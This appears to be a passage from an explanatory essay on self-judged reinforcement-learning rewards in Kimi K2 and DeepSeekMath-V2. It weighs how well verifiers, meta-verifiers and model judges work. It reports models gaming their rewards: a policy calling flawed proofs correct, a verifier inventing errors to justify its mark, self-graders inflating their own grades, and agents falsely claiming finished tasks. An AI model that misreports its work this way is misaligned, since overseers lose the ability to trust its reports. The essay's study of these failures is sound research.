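Moonshot also trained K2 with a separate judge, used to detect factual claims that the provided text did not support. It modelled this judge on the framework behind FACTS Grounding, a public test. K2 scored 88.5 on that test, the highest in the comparison. A reward that resembles a test is likely to raise the score on that test more than on others. On FaithJudge, another test of unsupported claims, K2 scored 92.6, just below Gemini 2.5 Flash at 93.2.

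All these results compare K2 with other models, which differ from it in size, data and training. The published evaluations don't compare K2 with a version trained without self-critique, which would show how much the method contributed.

### A verifier for mathematical proofs

An answer key can confirm a final number but not the reasoning behind it, and many proofs have no final number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to write proofs in ordinary language and used another, a reference-free judge called the verifier, to grade them. The verifier lists the errors it finds and scores a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

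Mathematicians provided the outside anchor. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked experts to mark a random sample. They then trained the verifier to match the experts:

reward = 1 − |verifier's mark − expert's mark|

This formula left a loophole because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right mark but invent the error that justified it. Experts therefore also marked the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to predict those marks. It checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the mark. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark reduced the reward when the verifier invented errors.

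On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier had also helped supply the reward. The verifier's accuracy in predicting the experts' marks, a more independent measure, stayed the same.

### Rewarding the policy for admitting errors

The proof-writing policy started as a copy of the verifier and trained with GRPO on the verifier's scores. Shao and colleagues report that when the policy wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could, however, repair errors that the verifier pointed out.

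Their remedy was to make the policy's self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × verifier's mark + 0.24 × (1 − |self-mark − verifier's mark|) × meta-verifier's mark for the self-assessment

The table shows the reward if the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks. In practice, a misleading assessment should earn less.

| Verifier's mark for the proof | Policy gives itself 1 | Policy gives itself 0.5 | Policy gives itself 0 |
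|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A policy receives a reward of 0.24 if it reports the flaw in a fatally flawed proof and 0 if it rates the proof perfect. Inflating the grade therefore lowers the reward in this setup, whereas Africa and Ting's self-grading models could raise theirs just by writing a higher grade.

However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which is not always the same as honesty. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a policy that also misses the flaw earns 1.00, while one that finds it and scores its own proof 0 earns only 0.76.

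### Replacing the experts with automatic labels

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported an error. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If it confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof received a mark of 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

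Repeated checks help when the verifier sometimes notices an error. Suppose a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a gap in a proof. Among 64 independent analyses, the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9%

But if the verifier never detects that kind of gap, all 64 analyses miss it and the procedure labels the proof correct. The next verifier then trains on that label and learns to accept the same gap.

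In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but don't give a rate. The experts' earlier marks still influenced the verifier, but experts no longer corrected it with new ones.

The policy and the verifier had separate weights while the policy trained. Between rounds, Shao and colleagues combined proof writing and verification in one model, which became the starting point for the next verifier. This may have helped the verifier evaluate the policy's newer proofs, but it also meant that flaws the policy had learned could carry over to the next verifier.

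### Results marked by people

Experts marked DeepSeekMath-V2's best proofs from three contests. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90.

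The scores reflect a large search as well as training. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without the verifier's reward, so the results don't show how much that reward added.

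The search also tested the verification, because it gave the model many chances to find a wrong proof that would pass. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model typically found real errors in its own proofs. This is encouraging, but the model fully solved all but four of the 24 problems, so there were few opportunities to catch it accepting a wrong proof.

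Other results are less independent. On 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school contest, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. However, DeepSeek's own final verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had trained to satisfy earlier versions of that verifier.

### Tools, images and agents

Moonshot also used model judges to teach K2 to use software tools. It generated more than 20,000 imaginary tools and had K2's training agents use them in a simulator, which Moonshot compares to a world model. A language-model judge checked each attempt against a rubric, and Moonshot kept only the attempts that passed, as examples for K2 to imitate. An error in the simulator or the judge could put a bad example into the training data. For programming, Moonshot added environments that run real code and test it.

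A program checked K2's responses against verifiable instructions, such as a length limit, and a language model judged the instructions that needed interpretation. Moonshot added another check for responses that falsely claimed to follow an instruction. The most common error of computer-use judges is to accept a similar false claim, that the agent has finished its task.

The next version of Kimi also took images and video. Moonshot based many of its visual rewards on fixed rules that compared the model's output with a known answer, such as how much a predicted box overlapped the correct one or how far a count was from the true number. Model judges scored qualities such as helpfulness and the appearance of finished work, often in addition to a verifiable reward, and Moonshot varied their rubrics to make reward hacking harder. For complex visual puzzles, feedback came from the original K2, a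 model from the same family, rather than from the policy itself.

SIMA 2's self-training relied more on a model's judgment of what happened on screen than Moonshot's visual training did. Moonshot used model judges at scale but left much of the visual checking to rules, so its training provides less evidence about whether a VLM can judge an open-ended attempt without a known answer.

### Successful models without control runs

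Companies choose which models to release and which training details to publish. If a self-judged run collapsed, the developer would probably stop it, change the reward and release a later model. Published accounts may therefore leave out many failed runs, and even a complete account of a successful run could not show how often the method fails.

The developers also chose most of the tests. Arena votes and expert-marked contests are useful checks, but they measure finished models that learned from many sources. K2's programming score, for example, depends heavily on training with unit tests, so it is weak evidence about the model's self-critique.

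*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists other large models trained with written criteria, including DeepSeek-V4, which used a model-generated reward on tasks that are hard to verify. According to the survey, developers often document these practices only partly. Practices also change quickly. Moonshot's newer model, *Kimi K3* (2026), which has 2.8 trillion parameters and built-in vision, may use different rewards from K2.

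Developers' accounts are useful because they describe training at large scale. K2 has more than 70 times as many parameters as the largest policy in Zhou's experiments, and it trained on many kinds of task at once. Its performance shows that a developer can include self-judged rewards in a large training run and still produce a capable model, at least when verifiable rewards make up part of the training. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows the same for difficult proofs when the judge first trains on expert marks.

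To measure what self-judgment contributes, a developer could make two copies of a model just before reinforcement learning, train both on the verifiable tasks, and add the self-judged tasks for only one. People could then compare the two copies' stories or proofs without knowing which copy wrote them. This would not require training a second model from scratch.
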